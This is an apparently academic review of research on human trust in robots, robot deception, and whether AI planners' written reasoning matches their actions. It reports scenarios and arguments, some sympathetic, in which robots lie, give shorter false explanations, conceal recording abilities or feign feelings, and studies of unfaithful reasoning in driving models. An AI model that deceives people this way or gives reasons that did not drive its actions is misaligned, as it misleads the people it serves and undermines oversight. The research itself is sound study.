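Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013) found in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* that people believed a hesitant robot more than a confident one. They had 38 undergraduates read puzzles aloud to a robot named Lucas through a chat program on a tablet. In one puzzle, James strengthens his heart if he exercises regularly, but he didn't strengthen it. Lucas then offered an explanation, and the student accepted or rejected it.

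All of Lucas's answers were recordings. With half the students, the robot acted confident before answering, opening its eyes wide and saying things like "That's easy." With the other half, it acted unsure, narrowing its eyes and saying things like "Hmm, that's a tough one." The explanations were the same for both groups. Students accepted 75% of them when the robot acted unsure and 63% when it acted confident.

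In a second experiment with 45 students, Lucas gave explanations for some puzzles and logical deductions for others. Looking unsure helped only with the explanations. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people take hesitation as a sign that the robot has thought hard and considered alternatives, which is more useful when a question has many possible answers.

The result of the first experiment is a little weak. The researchers report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which is appropriate when a difference in the other direction wouldn't count. But they call the other direction the "intuitive prediction," so a two-tailed test would have been better. It gives a p-value of about 0.08, although a second analysis, which allowed for differences between students and puzzles, did give 0.04. No group heard Lucas answer neutrally, so the hesitation may not have helped. Perhaps the students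 disliked hearing a robot call a confusing puzzle easy.

Lucas's hesitation differs from the table-carrying robot's hedge, "I think I know the best way," because Lucas commented on the puzzle's difficulty, which the students could see for themselves. Unlike the confidence figures in the building search, Lucas's manner also gave the students no information about whether a particular answer was right.

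Behavior unrelated to what a robot says can also affect whether people believe the robot. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 students looked for hidden cubes with a robot that was either attentive or inattentive to them and found either useful or useless cubes. The paper's main claim is that people will trust an attentive robot even if it is wrong.

Researchers often measure *source credibility*, which combines how competent, trustworthy and well-meaning a speaker seems. These ratings may have little to do with whether the speaker is telling the truth. In a German online experiment, 338 people, most of them students, watched a human, a humanoid robot or a smart speaker give either correct or false information about a reform of student aid. They rated the humans as more trustworthy and well-meaning than the machines, but their ratings did not differ significantly between correct and false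 information.

### When a robot contradicts someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested a case in which a mistake could affect someone's health. They showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot in a family home. The robot tells a user that it is 4 p.m. and time for their medication, but the user remembers that the medication is due at 5 p.m. Participants imagined being the user and chose when to take it.

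The robot only repeated the time to some participants, but gave others a detailed explanation based on its system records, including the use of an iPad and the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was.

Most participants believed the robot, or at least did as it said. In all, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 4 p.m., while 53 chose 5 p.m. and the rest gave other answers. Among those who chose one of the two times, 68% went with the robot. The share was 73% when it gave no explanation and 63% when it cited its records, but the difference wasn't significant. Neither the explanation nor the robot's sociability significantly affected any of five ratings of performance trust and moral trust.

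The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. When the robot just repeated the time, 50% thought the most likely reason was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering, and only 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. When the robot cited its records, those shares were 22% and 35%. People's choices were also closely related to what they thought had happened.

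| Most likely reason for the disagreement | People who chose the robot's time |
|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 87% |
| The clocks had changed | 63% |
| The robot was at fault | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the information | 34% |

Wang and colleagues call it overtrust when people followed a robot that they thought was faulty or that someone else might have altered. That may be too harsh, because the video doesn't show which time was right. If a doctor had changed the prescription and a partner had updated the schedule, the robot's time would be correct. Taking medication an hour early may also have seemed harmless. Ideally, a participant with doubts would check the label or call the pharmacy, but the main choices were to take the medication at one time or the other, or not at all.

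Participants were also judging a fictional user's memory, which is easier to doubt than their own. Someone who has taken a pill at five o'clock every day for years would probably be harder to persuade.

The trust ratings would not have shown the explanation's main effect. Someone who suspects that a partner edited the schedule can doubt what the robot says about the medication without trusting the robot less, since it is accurately repeating its records.

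### Doubting the people behind the robot

When people doubt a robot, they seem mostly to doubt the particular thing it says or offers. They are less likely to suspect the robot itself of hidden motives, and they don't automatically blame its owners instead.

The best evidence for this comes from *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), which measured these suspicions separately. In the study, 855 people imagined buying a used car worth about $30,000. A human or robot seller offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000, without explaining the huge discount. Participants then rated whether something might be wrong with the car, and whether the seller and the dealership's manager had a hidden agenda. The huge discount raised suspicion by the following amounts on a seven-point scale.

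| Target of suspicion | Human seller | Robot seller |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| The seller | 1.34 | 0.56 |
| The manager | 1.10 | 0.51 |

The increase was largest for the car with both sellers, but the researchers asked three questions about the car and only one each about the seller and the manager, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons between columns. At the low price, people suspected the manager less if the seller was a robot than if it was a human (by 0.46 points, p = 0.015), so they did not shift blame from the robot to its manager.

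People also thought the robot was much less motivated by self-interest than the human (2.77 versus 5.28). This may have protected the robot with the cookies, since listeners who can't think of anything the robot would gain have less reason to look for a trick. The same belief could also protect a dishonest company, which does have something to gain.

People still said they would buy the car despite their suspicion. With a robot seller, the odds that they would say yes were 7.5 times higher at $5,000 than at $29,900, though the risk was easier to take because the money was imaginary.

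Some people imagine a human controlling the robot. In *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), 664 people read that a human or one of five robots had offered them a parking spot, in some cases with $10 for using it. The researchers asked those who read about a robot whether they had thought someone was controlling it remotely. The published statistics imply that about 111 of them, or roughly one in five, had. Among these people, each additional point of suspicion toward the robot came with 0.96 points more suspicion toward the controller.

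Naming a company with an obvious motive may not be enough to make people suspicious of its robot. In *The robotic mentalist* (2022), 200 people in a laboratory asked a Pepper robot to recommend gift vouchers. Half of them were told that a student research project supported the robot. The others were told that a company selling vouchers did, and the robot then recommended only that company's vouchers, with the company's logo on its screen. The company's support made no significant difference to the robot's credibility, people's interest in buying the vouchers, or their willingness to give up points in a quiz for the robot's hints.

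The paper attributes this to people focusing on the robot and overlooking the organization using it. But the comparison was fairly weak, since people rated the company's motives as only half a point more manipulative than the student project's on a seven-point scale. More than a quarter of participants also couldn't correctly remember which kind of organization it was.

The vouchers were also ordinary gifts, such as a city trip, that suited almost anyone, so people had nothing strange to explain. The healthcare robot's users had to make sense of a disagreement, and when the robot's records pointed to the family's shared account, over a third of them suspected that someone else had changed the schedule. People may start to wonder who is behind a robot only when it says something odd and they have some idea of who could be responsible.

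## What people and philosophers count as a robot lie

When a robot fails, people generally want it to say why. In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (2021), Han, Phillips and Yanco showed people a video in which someone asks Baxter, a two-armed robot, to hand over a cup that is slightly out of its reach. The researchers didn't tell viewers that the cup was too far away. Depending on the version, Baxter did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it while repeatedly moving an arm toward it, and in half of the versions it also shook its head. Viewers of every version said the robot should explain itself. They wanted a short explanation at the time, much like one a person would give. The researchers repeated the study with 366 people, and the main conclusions held.

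Baxter's gestures were a poor substitute for words because people took the headshake for disobedience and couldn't tell what the arm movements were for. Ngo (2024) ran a related experiment in person with a robot that failed to pick up blocks, and people found its spoken explanations more humanlike than its gestures or projected images.

Han and Yanco (2020) analyzed why 372 people wanted the robot Baxter to explain its failures, in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*. The most common reason, given by 26%, was that the robot hadn't done what they expected. Another 22% wanted to know whether it could and would do the task properly, about 12% wanted to fix it or have someone else fix it, and 6% wanted to correct their own mistakes. A false explanation would be useless for most of these purposes. If Baxter couldn't reach a cup but said its battery was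 flat, someone might charge it and then ask for the same cup again.

It's easy to say in a survey that a robot should explain itself, though. People who had to listen to Tiago confirm obvious grocery requests found it tiresome, so people who want an explanation when a robot fails probably don't want one for everything it does.

### Three deceptions

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to judge a robot that deceives someone. Each person read one of three stories, based on three types of deception described by the philosopher John Danaher:

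- In *external state deception*, a robot misrepresents something in the world. Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot says he will be home soon.
- In *hidden state deception*, a robot conceals an ability. Alex rents a house with a robot housekeeper that seems only to clean, but it secretly records video.
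- In *superficial state deception*, a robot feigns an ability or inner state. A robot helping Anita carry a couch in a store says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." It can't feel anything, but Anita tells it to stop and gets another worker to help.

| | Lie to Maria | Secret recording | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
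| Called the behavior deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it couldn't be justified | 6% | 36% | 23% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness but approved of it far more. Most of those who defended it said it prevented harm or spared her feelings. A few defended the secret recording as protection against crime or a way to check the cleaning. Nearly all the common justifications for the feigned soreness were that the robot was trying to bond with its coworkers.

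These ratings reflect the three stories more than the three types of deception. The lie protects a sick woman from grief, while the complaint about soreness leaves someone else to carry the couch. Participants would presumably rate a robot much worse if it lied to Maria to sell her something. They may have disliked the recording mainly as an invasion of privacy, since guests would also object to a camera hidden in a smoke detector. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that using one story per type is a limitation.

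The justifications are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?", which prompts people to invent a defense even if they don't find it convincing. The number of people who refused to justify the robot's behavior is more informative.

In the recording story, 80% of participants said that someone besides the robot was being deceptive, usually the property's owner. In each of the other stories, about three quarters named nobody else. People seem more likely to call someone besides the robot deceptive when that person has an obvious use for the deception.

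It may be hard for robots to talk the way people expect without feigning inner states. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations people expect from robots into categories that include feelings and desires, with desires often marked by "want" or "need". The table-carrying robot's "I need to be able to see the door" describes a camera in terms of needs, and few people would call that deceptive. But "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow" predicts a feeling the robot will never have.

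### Can a robot lie?

Only 55% of Rosero and colleagues' participants called it deceptive to tell Maria that her dead husband would be home soon. Kneer (2021) got a much clearer answer in *Can a Robot Lie?*, which used a less sympathetic lie. In his story, a guest asks Ken, a hotel receptionist, to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others read that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions.

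Kneer analyzed answers from 333 people. When the manager was in her office, 92% said that Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, she had just gone out without Ken knowing, so what he said was accidentally true. In that case, 75% said the human lied and 64% said the robot did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In every version, roughly three quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, and people blamed the robot about as much as the human.

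The 55% and 92% figures may be compatible because the studies asked different questions. Kneer asked whether Ken lied and offered only "yes" and "no", whereas Rosero and colleagues asked whether the robot was deceptive and let people answer "not sure", which 22% did about the lie to Maria. People may also hesitate to call a kind falsehood deceptive.

Kneer's story also makes it easy to accept that the robot lied, because it states what Ken "knows" and "thinks", so readers don't have to decide whether a robot can think. A harder test would describe only what the robot's sensors detected and what the robot said. Kneer asked how much blame Ken deserved but not how much the hotel deserved, so participants couldn't say they held the hotel responsible.

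In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) found that people apply the word "lie" to questions and commands that take for granted something the speaker believes is false. By this standard, a robot that says "Step around the broken tile" could be lying if it has detected no broken tile.

### The robot's lie or the designer's

According to *AI Deception* (2023), the traditional definition of lying is saying something you believe is false in order to make the listener believe it. If robots have no beliefs or intentions, they can't lie in this sense, even when their statements are false, though the people who design or operate them can.

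One response is to drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* uses a definition in which someone lies if they assert something they believe is untrue or don't believe is true. This covers human cases such as bald-faced lies, which the speaker knows will fool nobody. But a machine without beliefs doesn't believe anything it says, so a recorded "Mind the step" would be a lie even when there is a step. Defenders of the definition could reply that such a machine doesn't assert anything, but then it can't lie at all.

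Kneer suggests that it is more useful to ask what the robot represents and what it is trying to achieve. For example, a robot can store the information that a door is open and have the goal of making a listener think it's closed. One can call these states beliefs and intentions or use more modest terms. *AI Deception* likewise argues that researchers can identify deceptive behavior even if AI systems don't strictly have beliefs or goals.

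By this test, the table-carrying robot couldn't lie, because its planner had no representation of what its sentences meant. A robot is a better candidate for lying if it checks a statement against its own information, finds the statement false, and says it anyway because of what the listener will believe. The designers of such a robot would still be responsible for building a machine that lies.

### When a false explanation is shorter

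*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) describes a planner that comes close to this. The planner has its own model of a task, $M_R$, and an estimate of what the listener thinks that model is, $M_H$. If the robot's plan $\pi$ looks foolish to the listener, the planner searches for the smallest set of corrections, $\varepsilon$, that would make the plan look best:

$$\min_{\varepsilon} |\varepsilon| \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ is optimal in } M_H + \varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon \text{ agrees with } M_R$$

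The last condition keeps the explanation consistent with what the robot takes to be true. Without it, according to the paper, the planner could give explanations it "knows are not true".

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a supervisor who asks a robot inside a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct ones. The supervisor, who has only the original blueprint, asks why. To explain truthfully, the robot has to mention rubble in two places. It could instead falsely say that there's no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks that door. Either false claim alone would make the robot's route look best.

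If a planner can search false explanations as well as true ones, the shortest explanation can get shorter but never longer. A planner that minimizes only length will therefore choose a lie whenever one is shorter than every true explanation. It will do so even though it has the information to identify the lie, which the table-carrying robot's planner lacks.

However, lies are harder for a planner to find than true explanations, which only require it to consider the differences between the two models. If each model contains 20 facts and they differ in 6, there are at most $2^6 = 64$ combinations to check. If the planner can also change facts on which the models agree, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's upper bound rises to $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. They also stress that a robot won't start lying this way by accident, because someone has to program it to.

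Misleading omissions are different, since the search for a short explanation can produce them unintentionally. In the example, the robot truthfully mentions the two piles of rubble but not a third obstruction. The supervisor later learns that a wall has collapsed, which seems to open a shortcut, and has to ask again why the robot didn't take it. A designer can prevent this by requiring explanations that remain valid as the listener learns more, though these can be longer.

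Chakraborti and Kambhampati also consider dropping the requirement that the plan be best according to the robot's own model. The robot could then justify any plan, including one that serves a goal the supervisor doesn't know about, and brevity would no longer be much of an excuse for doing so.

### Would people accept such lies?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked people to imagine two teammates searching a building for earthquake victims. One group (49 people) imagined having a human teammate, a second (50 people) judged a robot's behavior toward a human teammate, and a third (48 people) imagined having a robot teammate.

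In one scenario, a searcher falsely reports that an area "is already explored and is all clear" so that the teammate will search elsewhere. Most people took a side on whether this was fine, but there was no consensus, and the three groups' answers didn't differ significantly. As in Kneer's study, whether the liar was a human or a robot seemed to make little difference.

People were more receptive to a false but shorter explanation of a route. About 60% approved of giving one to a robot teammate. When participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell unless the teammate was a robot. People apparently don't mind much if someone lies to a robot, but a designer can't infer much from that about whether they want a robot to lie to them.

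The researchers also asked about an accurate explanation that had played no part in the planning. Only 15% objected to giving one to a human teammate, and support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. The camera sentence at the table is roughly this kind of explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that one could call such after-the-fact explanations lies, but it reserves the word for information the speaker knows is false. The survey suggests most people would agree.

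The questions probably made lying look better than it is. Participants had to say whether it was "fine to provide this untrue information since it achieves greater teaming performance", so they judged the lie on the assumption that it would work. In a real search, the robot might report an area as clear, intending to search it next, and then break down, and nobody else would know to look there. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) conclude in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, an earlier version of the paper, that the public seems positive toward lying for the greater good, but this is too generous because the answers split into two camps.

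### For and against letting robots lie

The philosophical case for permitting some lies rests on conflicts between social rules. Isaac and Bridewell (2017) argue in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* that robots sometimes need to deceive. As Rosero and colleagues describe their view, honesty is a standing norm that normally guides behavior, but a more important norm can override it. For this reason, someone might insincerely praise a depressed friend's haircut. A robot that could never do the same would sometimes hurt people.

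*Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* places Noel and Amanda Sharkey among the critics who think that robot deception has harmful consequences and is also wrong in itself. On that view, a robot wrongs the person it deceives even if the outcome is good. A defender of white lies can answer that people don't usually condemn a friend who makes a kind but insincere remark about a haircut. But the friend knows the person well, while a company's robot may apply the same policy to thousands of strangers.

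Danaher sees a robot's concealed abilities as a potential betrayal, since the robot may be serving someone else's interests while appearing to serve the user. He is less concerned about feigned emotions. According to Rosero and colleagues, he and others hold that these needn't be deceptive if the robot displays them consistently and in suitable situations, and if its design gives people a proper idea of what it can do. Critics worry that such displays leave people open to manipulation or gradually weaken their ability to read real social cues.

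Giving people accurate expectations may not be enough to avoid deceiving them. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes "partial deception", in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still empathize with it or hesitate to hurt it. Anita might know that the robot has no muscles and still feel bad about letting it carry the couch.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare lying robots with doctors, who once had considerable freedom to deceive patients for their own good. Support for this has declined, partly because it erodes trust. A placebo works only if the patient trusts the doctor, and it stops working once patients learn that doctors hand out placebos. A rescue robot would have the same problem. If people know that it sometimes falsely says an area is clear to get them to move along, they have reason to doubt its honest reports too.

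They suggest that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent to it in advance. But consent may not mean much if people give it by accepting a user agreement. Rosero and colleagues cite a report that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner captured images of people, including some on the toilet, that later leaked onto social media. The manufacturer, iRobot, said those people had agreed to the recording.

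For robots doing practical work with people, the case for lying looks weak. The lie about the swimming pool only avoids mentioning one extra fact. The case for lying to Maria is much stronger, because the truth would hurt her and she would soon forget it. But the story leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the robot says, "He isn't here right now. Would you like to tell me about him?" That is accurate and might comfort her, though someone who thinks it is deceptive to try to leave her false belief in place would object to it too.

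### A trick that people enjoyed

Some deception is meant to be fun. Turkish ice cream vendors tease customers by offering a cone and repeatedly pulling it away before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does this with a cone-shaped object on a 55-centimeter rod. The arm tracked the person's hand and dodged it with tricks such as hopping sideways or swinging the cone away in a large arc.

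The researchers recruited 91 people and analyzed data from 90. Each person received the cone once in the ordinary way and once with the tricks, in random order, and rated the robot after each handover. The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and engaging, but people felt less safe and rated the robot lower on ethics, transparency and benevolence, the three parts of moral trust that the questionnaire measured (all p < 0.001).

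People found the teasing robot much less reliable but slightly more competent, presumably because dodging a hand takes skill. Averaging the two ratings into a single performance trust score would have partly hidden this difference.

Teasing for longer didn't significantly change the ratings. The tricks also didn't consistently affect how much people would pay for an ice cream from the robot, although those who got the longest routine offered $9.87 after the teasing handover, compared with $4.59 after the ordinary one.

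Lower moral trust doesn't necessarily mean that people thought the robot had wronged them, since a robot that snatches a cone away really is less transparent than one that hands it over. The deceptive robot also moved faster and less predictably near people's hands, which could explain much of the drop in perceived safety. Testing a robot that twirled the cone with the same flourishes, but never pretended to offer it, would help separate the effects of deception from those of movement.

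### Reading about a lie and hearing one

Kim and colleagues' participants met the robot that tricked them. Rosero's and Kneer's participants read stories about robots deceiving other people, and they knew facts that the deceived characters didn't. Maria doesn't know that her husband is dead, for example, and Alex doesn't know about the recording. Surveys like these can show what people condemn once they know the facts, but not whether they would notice a lie, believe it or act on it.

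They also can't show what people would do after finding out. In the asteroid game, Echo's opponents tended to agree that it had lied to them, but most didn't take revenge at the next opportunity. Someone who rates a lying robot at −75 might keep using it if it cleans well.

People may also judge a robot differently once they have spent time with it. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study in which older adults met a real robot that displayed emotions, only 21% said it was emotionally deceptive. That figure can't be compared directly with the 55% who called the feigned soreness deceptive, because the researchers deliberately kept the emotional displays mild and no one had to do physical work because of them. But everyone who found the robot deceptive was moderately or highly attached to it, and a short story about a stranger's robot is unlikely to produce that attachment.

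Online studies still have value, since Ngo's findings on spoken explanations suggest that their results can agree with those of in-person studies. But agreement about which explanation people prefer doesn't show how they would react to a lie. To learn that, researchers could have a robot give a harmless false reason during a real task, let people discover that it was false, and see whether they follow the robot's next instruction.

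## Tests of whether a robot's stated reasons match its decisions

To test how people react to a robot's false reason, researchers must know that the reason is false. They can check a claim about the world, such as whether a building is safe, by inspecting the building. To check a robot's explanation of its own behavior, they have to find out what made it act, and how hard that is depends on where the explanation came from.

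### Where explanations come from

A programmer wrote the table-carrying robot's sentence about its camera in advance. If someone had turned the camera to face backward, the robot would still have pushed clockwise and said that it needed to see the door, because its planner didn't take the camera into account. A programmer who scripts a sentence has to guess that it will fit the situation in which the robot says it.

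Wang, Pynadath and Hill's building-search robot computed its explanations from the probabilities in its planner. A different microphone reading could have changed both its stated confidence and its verdict. This makes the explanation a much better guide to the decision, but it can still be inaccurate. When the faulty camera missed a gunman, the robot accurately reported the camera's reading, but the reading was wrong. The designers also choose which numbers the robot mentions, and they may leave out the one that mattered most.

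A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Some versions write out their reasoning before they move, a technique that robotics researchers borrowed from language models. No programmer wrote these sentences and no formula derives them from the robot's decision. The network produces text and movements because it learned from examples that contained both. Its text can misdescribe the scene, and it can also be wrong about the robot's own behavior in two ways:

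- The robot states a plan, and its movements don't carry it out. For example, it writes that it will pick up the soup and then picks up the cream cheese. This plan is not kept.
- The robot gives a reason that didn't produce the action. For example, a car writes that it is slowing down for a cyclist, but it is really responding to the brake lights ahead. This reason is not faithful, even if there is a cyclist and the car does slow down.

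A bystander can see that the robot is holding cream cheese, but a passenger who sees a cyclist and feels the car slow down cannot tell that the cyclist didn't cause it to slow.

### The right plan and the wrong object

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied plans that a robot doesn't keep. They used a simulated robot arm that does household tasks, such as putting soup and butter in a basket. Their model writes a list of steps, what it has done so far and what it needs to do next. On familiar tasks, its written plans were right every time in one test, and most failures happened because its movements didn't follow the plan. (Wu and colleagues call this a lack of "faithfulness," but what they measure is whether the plan is kept.)

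The training helps explain the mismatch. It rewarded the model for reproducing the text and movements in its examples, but not for making its own movements achieve what its own text described. Movement also seems harder to learn than planning, since these models start out with a good grasp of language and images.

To fix the mismatch, Wu and colleagues had the robot try out its movements before committing to them:

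1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten movement sequences for that step.
3. A simulator works out how each sequence would end.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, compares pictures of each outcome with the written step and judges whether they match.
5. The robot uses the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

This doesn't require any retraining, and it increased the share of tasks that the robot completed.

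| Type of task | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

The gains are large, but ten tries could have helped more. With the new camera angle, the unaided model managed to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it 8% of the time. If each try had an independent 8% chance of success and GPT-4o never made a mistake, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeded would be

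$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{10} \approx 0.57$$

The robot actually succeeded 10% of the time. Either the ten tries tended to fail in the same way, or GPT-4o approved the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only choose among movements the model generates, and that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is holding an object. When they trained the model on their smallest set of examples, the check didn't help with new combinations (16% with it, 18% without).

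The more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The robot tried its ten sequences in ten copies of its world. Once GPT-4o approved one, the researchers set every copy to the state in which that try had ended, which erased the other tries. The robot never had to repeat the movement and find out whether the prediction was right. A real robot that drops the soup can't undo it, so it would need a simulator to predict what would happen in its actual kitchen, and some of those predictions would be wrong.

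The check gives the written plan some influence over what the robot does. If the plan had "butter" instead of "soup," GPT-4o would approve a different sequence. But the check would also make a robot with a wrong plan carry it out more reliably. It can't show whether a robot's reasons are faithful, because "Now I need to pick up the soup" describes an action without giving a reason for it.

### Better driving without better reasons

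*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons that self-driving models write. It distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model made its decision. A car can brake in time while giving a reason that played no part in the decision, or drive badly and explain why faithfully.

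Foutter and colleagues began with Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip company Nvidia. Its developers first train it to imitate examples of driving with written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. The researchers compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations really differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version's planned path was closer to the one the car had taken.

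If the reasoning determined the path, better paths should mostly have come with better reasoning. Between the earlier and later versions, the car's sideways position improved most reliably when its explanation also improved. But the later version also often planned better paths when its explanation was no better than the earlier version's, when it was worse, and when neither explanation fitted the scene.

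Foutter and colleagues fairly call the link between reasoning and driving "weak and inconclusive," but the evidence that the link is weak is also inconclusive. They divided 200 scenes into six categories, so some categories may contain only a few scenes. An explanation may also be faithful even if it stays the same while the driving improves. "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so training could improve the braking while the reasoning still decides whether the car brakes.

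### Five checks on a car's reasoning

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner to write in a fixed format: a description of the scene, a justification for its next move, a named maneuver such as "lane keeping," and the car's planned positions for the next six seconds. They ran five checks on whether these parts agree with the camera image and with one another.

The planner first learned by imitation. The researchers then trained it further in several ways, including rewarding it for accurate paths alone or for both accurate paths and consistent reasoning. These are the shares of about 20,000 German driving scenes in which three versions passed each check.

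| Check | Imitation only | Rewarded for paths | Rewarded for paths and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The maneuver fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| The path carries out the maneuver | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path carries out the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
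| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The last check is useful because a justification can describe a stronger action than the named maneuver requires. For example, a planner could write that it must brake hard for a cyclist, name a maneuver that only involves slowing down, and then slow only slightly.

The reward for consistency came from Pinocchio, a smaller model that the researchers trained to spot contradictions, using examples labeled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Rewarding consistency made the planned paths only about 4% less accurate than rewarding paths alone. But another method, in which a judge compared the planner's reasoning with the reasoning in expert examples, did nearly as well as Pinocchio, passing all five checks 57.5% of the time.

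Gemini also scored the final results, after the planner had learned to score well with a model that imitated Gemini's judgments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what Gemini scores highly. Having people re-grade a sample after the training would have helped to rule this out. Even with this advantage, the best planner failed at least one check in almost four out of ten scenes.

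The planner also learned to explain itself from after-the-fact guesses about why a car had moved as it did. To create these examples, the researchers showed Gemini a scene and the path that the car took over the next six seconds, then had it justify the move without mentioning that it had seen the path. When the planner drives, it writes its justification before it plans its path, so the justification may still guide the path, but training on these examples doesn't guarantee that it will.

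### Why passing every check doesn't prove the reason caused the action

One check tests whether the scene description is accurate, two use the path to test whether the car does what it said it would, and two test whether the text makes sense. None tests whether the stated reason is what caused the decision. A car that writes that it is slowing for a cyclist but is responding to brake lights can pass all five, because there is a cyclist, a cyclist is a good reason to slow down, and the car slows down.

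Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner may produce perfectly consistent text while computing its path without using that text. In their view, a faithful planner must pass all five checks, but passing them doesn't prove that a planner is faithful.

Even the first half of that claim seems too strong. Suppose a car mistakes a mailbox for a child, writes that a child is about to cross, and brakes because of this mistake. Its description fails a check against the image but faithfully explains why it braked. Foutter and colleagues' argument works only if every step in a faithful planner's reasoning also follows sensibly from the one before.

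Their own definition of faithfulness is about what would happen if someone changed the reasoning. In simplified form, it requires that

$$p(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o) = p(a \mid z')$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $z$ is the written reasoning and $a$ is the action. The term $do(z = z')$ means researchers replace the reasoning with a different text, $z'$. The equation requires the action to depend only on the new text. If the planner writes "lane keeping" and researchers change this to "turn right," the car should plan a right turn, even if it would have stayed in its lane based on the image alone.

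This definition is very strict. A car that writes "slow down for the cyclist" and then uses the image to judge how hard to brake would not meet it, because the image still affects the car's action directly, even though most people would call the stated reason faithful. A more useful test would measure how much the action changes when researchers change the text, and whether it changes as the new text implies.

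Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical as a direct training goal. They did include a comparison planner whose reward depended on swapping in alternative reasoning from stored earlier examples. It passed all five checks about as often as the planner they rewarded only for accurate paths (43.9% versus 43.4%). The checks can't measure faithfulness, so the swaps may still have made the planner more faithful.

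### Taking away the tree

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the scene. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car whose stated reason for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the road. If someone edits the tree out of the image and the car still changes lanes, its decision didn't depend on the tree.

If the car now goes straight, the tree affected its decision, but the written reasoning may not have. The car could have responded to the image directly and written its explanation separately. A passenger probably wouldn't care, because "there's a tree in the way" would still be a true answer to why the car changed lanes. An engineer might care a lot, because written reasoning is supposed to help the car handle situations that were rare in its training, and it can't do that if it has no effect on where the car goes.

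Foutter and colleagues tested planners on 66 driving scenes to which they had used AI to add hazards, including fires, vehicles driving the wrong way and falling cyclists; the tree was only an illustration. Gemini judged whether each planner's reasoning and path responded appropriately to the hazard, and whether the reasoning correctly explained the path. The published percentages imply these counts.

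| Planner | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Reasoning accounted for the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for paths and consistency | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Rewarded for paths | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

According to the paper's abstract, training for faithfulness made a planner 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo. The difference is two scenes, which could easily be due to chance.

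The best planner's results don't show much of a link between its reasoning and its driving either. If the two had responded to hazards independently, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance. The reasoning accounted for the path in five, though the comparison is rough because Gemini's standard was a bit higher than requiring both to respond. In the other 16 scenes where the path responded appropriately, the reasoning didn't properly explain why. Perhaps the hazard affected the path without going through the text, or perhaps the car was going to slow down anyway.

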